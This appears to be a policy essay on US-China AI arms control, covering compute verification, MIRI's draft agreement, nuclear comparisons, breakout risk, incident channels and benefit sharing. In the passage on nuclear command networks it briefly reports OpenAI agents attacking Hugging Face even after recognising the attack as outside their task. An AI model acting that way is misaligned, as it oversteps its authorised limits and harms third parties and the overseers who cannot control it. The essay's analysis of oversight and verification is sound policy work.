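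Inspectors could check declared work by running parts of it again. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this idea, and an early proposal for proving how a model was trained without revealing private data, to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. Inspectors would not need to repeat everything. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k randomly chosen records will include at least one false one is

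1 − (1 − f)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. But if the operator needs to falsify only one in a million, the same check will miss the false records 99.7 per cent of the time. AI chips can also give slightly different results when they run the same program twice. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, and an operator could hide information in them.

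Power meters could show whether an operator's declared work accounted for all the electricity it used. This would be easy if every program used chips equally efficiently, but efficiency varies, and an operator could understate how efficiently its programs run. If its declared work could run at 40 per cent of the chips' full speed and it claimed to manage only 36 per cent, it would have a tenth of its computing power left for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a way to estimate how efficiently a program could run.

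Verification methods that rely on people are available now. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and ask to visit suspicious buildings, and an agreement could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. They can also interview engineers and protect those who report violations. If each person on a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being reported that year by at least one of them. For a project of 20, the chance is 18 per cent. Whistleblowing is therefore less useful against small projects, and AI that replaces researchers would make projects smaller.

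If six independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. However, a tap or sensor in a declared data centre can't detect activity at a hidden site. A government that used only a few loyal staff could also weaken the three human layers at once.

Baker and colleagues think that people could provide some assurance of compliance with little preparation, but that a state could probably evade the technical layers of verification until researchers had made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

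### MIRI's draft agreement

A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at MIRI is much stricter than most proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

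At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would pass the lower limit in 18 days but take about five years to reach the upper one, which leaves a large safety margin at first. After four years of the usual progress in methods, however, the same chips could train a model as capable as that five-year run would produce in about three weeks. Developers might also combine many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this would lose little efficiency, in which case a hundred groups of 16 chips could reach the upper limit in 18 days.

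Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and look for signs of forbidden projects. But an idea for a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Monitoring these experts would also reveal less if AI did the research. The draft agreement is meant to take effect before AI can do that, but Rendall and colleagues already see possible early stages of a self-sustaining loop in which AI advances AI research.

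MIRI believes that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, which seems to contradict the Oxford study. They differ mainly because MIRI would allow more intrusion and disruption. Inspectors would have continuous physical access, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Harack and colleagues want a system that can check even secret military computing without stopping it.

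Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some useful AI and the American lead, might leak sensitive information, and could provide tools for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. A government that thought the danger was much smaller would have little reason to agree, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025.

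If a country broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but its members could eventually disrupt the forbidden project. This resembles MAIM's threat of sabotage, except that governments would have agreed on the rules beforehand and would have evidence from inspectors.

### Inspection and secrecy

To show that it has not trained a forbidden model, a laboratory may have to reveal its code, data and existing models, which a rival would want to copy. Inspectors might also learn what an armed force was using AI for. Even a list of chip locations would be useful to a government planning an attack.

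Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. An operator would send its records there, the inspecting state would send its tests, and only the results would come out. Armed forces could put some of their chips in portable containers, let inspectors examine and seal them, and then move them to secret locations. In a follow-up article in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The proposal depends heavily on the data centre's security, because a spy who got inside would find both countries' most valuable AI in one place.

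Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues. They argue that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is part of almost everything a modern state does. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined a general-purpose AI model closely enough to know that no army was using it might learn a great deal about the country's armed forces and economy.

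This is a strong argument against trying to ban military uses while allowing civilian ones. It applies less to a limit on the size of training runs, because such a limit would cover every large run and inspectors would not need to know what each run was for. Secrecy remains a problem, but the neutral data centre is meant to reduce it. Vaynman and Volpe do not think technical measures could reduce it enough.

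They suggest that states try to keep AI weapons recognisable instead of controlling AI itself. Military systems could carry a digital watermark, use special chips or run on separate networks. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, which made the two much easier to tell apart.

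An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and require others to follow them in return for advanced military AI. Companies might join to avoid losing customers, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year. But a state could cheat by leaving out the watermark, so the cartel would still need audits.

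The cartel would also do little about loss of control, since a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model without putting it in a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage and nobody could keep a secret lead for long. It would therefore suit gradual changes that AI made to existing weapons, but not the sudden breakthrough that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

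### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Many people who want an international body for AI think of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's methods could offer AI governance.

Nuclear inspectors can measure things that an owner cannot easily fake. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors could also measure chips and electricity, but these show only how much computing a country does. A data centre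 can use the same amount of power whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Researchers cannot yet reliably look inside a model and establish what it might do.

The amount of material that inspectors have to find also shrinks as AI training becomes more efficient. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If bomb-making had improved as quickly as AI training, a country would need less than 3 kilograms after one year and about 100 grams after four. An AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limits, and each reduction would bring more businesses and universities under inspection.

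The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to apply most strictly to the United States and China, which also have the most to hide. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, and they show that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections. But such agreements can also end for reasons that have little to do with technology. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

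Even good inspections do not force a country to comply. According to an essay published by Minval, a news site in Azerbaijan, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes mainly because of American pressure, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection. Neither the United States nor China could put that kind of pressure on the other.

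### Breakout

Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance with a limit to the forbidden capability. A country could break out more slowly by using hidden chips, or more quickly by expelling inspectors and using its declared chips. In the earlier example, 100,000 declared chips would pass MIRI's upper limit in about seven hours and reach 10^26 operations in 30 days. After two more years of progress in methods, the same chips could train a model as capable as the 30-day one in just over three days. Other governments would know immediately that the country had left the agreement, but they might not have time to respond.

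Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. They estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling because people would lose the AI they already use. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on inspectors being able to order a data centre's power cut, but a government that had just expelled the inspectors would probably control the switch. Keeping some of each country's chips abroad might help. If half the 100,000 chips were in a neutral country, the government could seize only 50,000, and its 30-day project would take 60 days.

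Tan sees a danger even if states only monitor each other's progress and agree on no limit. If monitoring shows that a rival will not be able to deploy AGI for a long time, the leading state can spend more time on safety without worrying that the rival will deploy first. But when the leader gets close to AGI, the other state also learns from monitoring that it is about to lose. Tan expects that state to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence, so verification would slow the race for most of its course but speed it up at the end.

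A state that was behind could sprint to deploy AGI only if it had a system to deploy. A country one month behind might have one, but a country two years behind would be more likely to consider sabotage or a preventive attack. A verified limit would make a sprint less likely, because both countries would have to stop well short of AGI. The risk would return if one of them was caught cheating or expected the agreement to collapse. Secrecy is not clearly safer, since a government that knows nothing about its rival's progress may fear at any moment that it is about to lose.

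Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits. In his model, if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the shared loss from disaster is ten times the cost of the project, the loser must receive about 45 per cent to keep the winner from deploying sooner than is best for the two states together. As the possible loss grows, the necessary share approaches half. But a promise to share the benefits faces the same commitment problem as a promise not to attack. The two states could instead develop and run a single system in a jointly controlled data centre. Neither would then have to trust the other to share the benefits later, but both would depend on the same system being safe.

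## Other measures to keep the peace during AGI development

Verified limits on AGI may be years away, but governments can make war less likely without them. They can guard against accidents and misunderstandings, reassure a rival that fears domination, and prepare for a transition to AGI that goes badly. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a few measures against accidents, mostly in outline. Researchers proposed the other ideas.

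| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Leaders' statement in 2024; US report of a wider understanding in 2026 | Procedures and exercises, but not decisions in a real crisis |
| No AI attacks on nuclear command networks without human approval | Expert proposal | Very little |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September 2026 | Whether reports match incidents that later come to light |
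| Military hotline for AI | Expert proposal | Whether anyone answers test calls |
| Promise not to attack AI projects | Expert proposal | Very little until somebody breaks it |
| Sharing the gains from AGI | Expert proposal | Payments, but not secret gains |
| Resilience against AI-related shocks | Expert proposal | Nothing to check, since each state acts alone |

### Human control over nuclear weapons

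In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. President Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

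There is little public evidence of what they agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If an AI picks 500 targets, a general could be involved by approving the list in a minute without anyone checking the targets. The planned boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 would also have satisfied Bessent's rule, because officers ordered it.

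A pledge not to let machines launch nuclear weapons is easy to keep while neither government wants them to. But a government might later automate retaliation if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. It might do so in secret, as the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret. Its rival could not easily find out, because inspecting the computers that carry launch orders would also reveal how to attack them. Governments could show each other written procedures, or let foreign experts watch an exercise in which officers reject a false warning. The exercise would show that people could overrule the machine, but not that they would if missiles appeared to be on the way.

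Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the 2024 pledge by adding detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk, and by bringing in Russia, Britain and France. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command networks (NC3) unrealistic, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In May 2026 CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to move talks about AI in nuclear operations to the working level. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries signed a broader declaration on military AI, but the United States and China both refused, as RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) recounts.

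### Attacks on nuclear command networks

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a "track-two" dialogue, in which American and Chinese experts meet without negotiating for their governments. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of both delegations, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua supports a proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings to begin by ranking the risks. Ranking them could help the two sides decide what to discuss first, even if they disagreed about the remedies.

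The experts made more specific proposals before the leaders' meetings of 2026. According to BOL News, Sisson said only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar rules that would also cover energy, finance and health care. He wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could claim to have it while giving machines very different levels of autonomy. Neither government has adopted these recommendations.

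A rule like Sisson's could stop two automated systems from attacking each other's networks before anyone intervened. It would still let a general order such an attack, and the victim would be unable to tell whether a person had approved it. A complete ban on entering a rival's nuclear networks would be clearer, since any intrusion would be a violation. But governments may want to keep spying on those networks, and spying software can look much like preparation for an attack.

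Armed forces would also have to make their AI obey the rule. An instruction to stay away from nuclear networks would not be enough, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even after identifying the attack as outside their task. A military could set technical limits on what its agents could reach and test those limits on copies of its own networks. It could describe the tests to a rival, but the rival would have to trust that it had deployed the same system it tested.

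### Reporting AI incidents

Governments have made the most progress in setting up ways to talk. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes. The first session took place that September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another exchange of views, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's term for AI in general, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"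 and said the exchange would take place in November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the next session would take place on 27 November. It is not clear whether it did. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen the week before, and China's account of that meeting promised more cooperation, but the summit was separate from the exchange the two governments had announced.

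EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a warning is useful only if the government sending it knows what has happened and the government receiving it has some reason to believe it.

Suppose Beijing finds an intruder in its missile warning network and puts the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion at 20 per cent. Suppose also that Washington would call to report 90 per cent of accidental intrusions, and would also call to falsely report half of its deliberate ones as accidents. If Washington calls, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 12 per cent. If it does not, the chance rises to 56 per cent.

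The channel would therefore give Beijing reason for alarm whenever Washington did not call, even though Washington might simply not know about an accident, just as OpenAI was slow to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the American government learned of only half of all accidents in time to report them, it would call just as often after an accident as after an attack, and Beijing could not use a call to tell which had happened. For the channel to work, each country would need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government within hours, and the companies would need to notice them.

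Governments could build some confidence by reporting small incidents to each other when tensions are low. If Washington told Beijing about an embarrassing accident that Beijing had not discovered, its later reports would be more believable. Beijing could also check the reports against what its own investigators found. But each report might reveal a weakness in American systems, or how capable an unreleased model was, so officials would be tempted to report as little as possible.

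Jiang also proposed a separate military hotline for AI. The Treasury led the first AI dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade talks, led it for China. In a crisis near Taiwan, it would be most important for the commanders who could halt an operation to talk to each other.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. However, officials may refuse to talk even when a hotline exists. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test calls can show that the equipment works and that a duty officer will answer, but not that a senior official will want to talk. The two sides would also need a way to verify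 who was calling, since AI can imitate voices.

### Whether more agreements are likely

The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House launched a project in November 2026 to identify measures against nuclear risks from AI that China, the United States and other nuclear powers might accept. Its opening paper describes ordinary arms control as stalled. New START had expired without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without agreement. But concern about AI had led to modest progress. Perry World House suggests that governments might therefore find it easier to cooperate on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

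Perry World House argues that diplomacy can keep up with AI because the pace at which armed forces adopt it matters more than the pace at which it changes. They adopt it slowly enough, in its view, for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This is persuasive for nuclear command, where there is still little AI, but less so for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which did not depend on military adoption. Perry World House also considers AI's commercial origins an advantage. Companies have already published some of their standards and tests, so an agreement could refer to those without exposing secret military programmes.

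The project still faces some old difficulties. Governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new, and domestic opponents can block an agreement. The project must also now satisfy three major nuclear powers. A rule that reassured China about the United States might leave Russia out, and a promise among all three would be harder to check than one between two.

### Promises of restraint

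A hotline does not help much if a government fears the rival's AGI itself. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of MAIM's threat of sabotage. Washington could make the promise part of its official doctrine, be more open about its intentions, and avoid using new AI-enabled capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others. The two countries could begin by cooperating on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

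Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for these promises to solve the problem on their own. He combines them with better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and society-wide protection against AI-related shocks. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

Mazarr's case for promises not to attack depends heavily on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. If so, no country will gain absolute power in a single moment, and each broken promise will do limited damage. If progress is sudden, a promise not to attack could fail when a government most wants to break it. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who expect a sudden change might act dangerously even if they are wrong.

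Parts of the strategy also conflict. American spies would need access to Chinese laboratories to follow their progress, but they could use the same access for sabotage, so China might take spying as a sign that the promise was false. Trying to stay even can also speed up a race. If the two countries are even but each overestimates the other's progress by a month, both will hurry to catch up.

A promise never to attack would be hardest to keep if the other country lost control of its AI. The two governments could make an exception for that case, but then either could claim it applied. They would do better to agree in advance to ask for an explanation and offer help before doing anything else, though this would still require the country that had lost control to admit it.

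The United States sent China mixed signals in November 2026. Bessent described the understanding on military AI as separate from competition, and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington wanted both to avoid an accident and to dominate.

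### Sharing the gains

If the loser of the race could expect a good share of the benefits, it would have less reason to deploy first or attack the winner. Increasing the loser's share makes losing better and winning worse, which raises Tan's threshold for pre-emption. The results below assume that the project costs 1 and that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe.

| Loser's share | Prize above which a state deploys first |
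|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| 25 per cent | 4 |
| 45 per cent | 20 |
| 49 per cent | 100 |

Small concessions achieve little when the prize is very valuable, because the loser has to receive nearly half of it before caution becomes attractive. If the split is exactly equal, each state would prefer the other to pay for the project, so they would also have to share the costs.

The country that expects to win may find an equal split too generous. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, and AGI built in a race has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If officials ignore the harm from unsafe AGI, the race is worth 40 to the United States, and they should accept an equal split only if cooperation raises the chance of safety to at least 80 per cent. If they count unsafe AGI as a loss of 200 for the United States, cooperation has to raise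 that chance only to 56 per cent. A government that takes loss of control seriously should therefore be much more willing to share.

The commitment problem arises here too, because the winner could stop sharing once it was too strong to punish. Doubt that the winner will keep sharing quickly revives the race. Suppose the agreed share is 45 per cent, and a government intends to keep its word but thinks there is only an even chance that its rival will. The government will then deploy first for any prize above about 6, compared with 20 if it could rely on its rival.

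Rival governments could make their promises to share the benefits of AGI more believable by sharing some in advance. Each might give the other a stake in its leading AI companies before either knew which would build AGI first, though a state can confiscate foreign-owned shares. Access to the AI itself would be harder to take back, but granting it could spread a system that nobody yet knew how to control. Auditors could track the payments but would have trouble valuing a discovery that the winner kept secret.

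Money would also not protect the loser from conquest. Most sharing proposals work best for things that are easy to divide, such as medicines and tax revenue. A government that fears for its survival wants security, which one state cannot simply transfer to another. Sharing is therefore likely to work better between countries whose nuclear deterrents remain secure.

### Riding out a bad transition

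Frelinger and Mueller designed their "AGI Rideout" strategy to get the United States through the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they changed. Frelinger and Mueller want this to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. They do not try to slow AI down, and they do not rely on winning the race, because they think an all-out race in the hope of a lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

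An American government could begin this work without any agreement with China, and would benefit from much of it even if AGI never arrived. It could also test its preparations, for example by cutting off a data centre in an exercise to see whether the hospitals and power companies that used it could keep operating. But exercises could miss a weapon that nobody had thought of. Rideout also does not directly prevent loss of control, because a system that kept running after a foreign attack might also keep running when its operators needed to stop it.

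Some countermeasures would worry a rival more than others. Equipment that jams approaching drones protects its owner and threatens little besides the drones. Software that disables the drones' command network might also work against a nuclear command network, and China would have to judge from the outside how the United States intended to use it.

Resilience could matter even without a war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents are inevitable when unpredictable AI agents work quickly inside complicated systems. He therefore thinks countries should compare their gains from AI minus the damage it does. Suppose two countries each earn 10 a year from advanced AI. One starts two years earlier but loses 4 a year to accidents, while the other loses 2. The first will be 12 ahead when the second begins, but the second will catch up six years later.

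This weakens the case for rushing, because a careful country could lose the sprint and still do better later. Jackson's reasoning would not reassure a government that expected to be conquered during those six years. Jackson also assumes that a country can limit the damage it suffers from accidents, but a faulty system could harm foreign networks and supply chains too. The careful country might then want to help its reckless rival become more resilient.

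### Protecting retaliatory forces without alarming a rival

A government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to attack or rush. Decoys and quieter submarines can give it that confidence without making it easier to disarm an enemy. Missile defences around missile bases could also protect a state's retaliatory force, but a shield over the whole country might stop a rival from retaliating after a first strike. Perry World House describes nuclear-armed states as choosing deterrence over cooperation, with examples including America's planned Golden Dome missile shield and France's decision to enlarge its arsenal.

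A sudden dispersal of submarines and mobile launchers can look like preparation for war. Governments could make some kinds of dispersal look less unusual in a crisis by announcing them in advance or carrying them out routinely. They would have to do this without revealing where the weapons were going.

The same problem is more acute for AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its posture, but he also suggests hiding, dispersing and defending parts of its AI infrastructure. Concealing data centres could discourage a preventive strike by making them harder to attack, but it would also make it harder for China to tell whether an American project was slowing down or about to succeed.

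Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other how many missile submarines they had, but not where those submarines were at sea. Countries might similarly declare how much computing power they had while keeping some of its locations secret. But AI chips are easy to hide, unlike a submarine under construction, so the declaration would be credible only if inspectors could count the chips. Those inspections would require a state to give up some of the secrecy that protected its projects.
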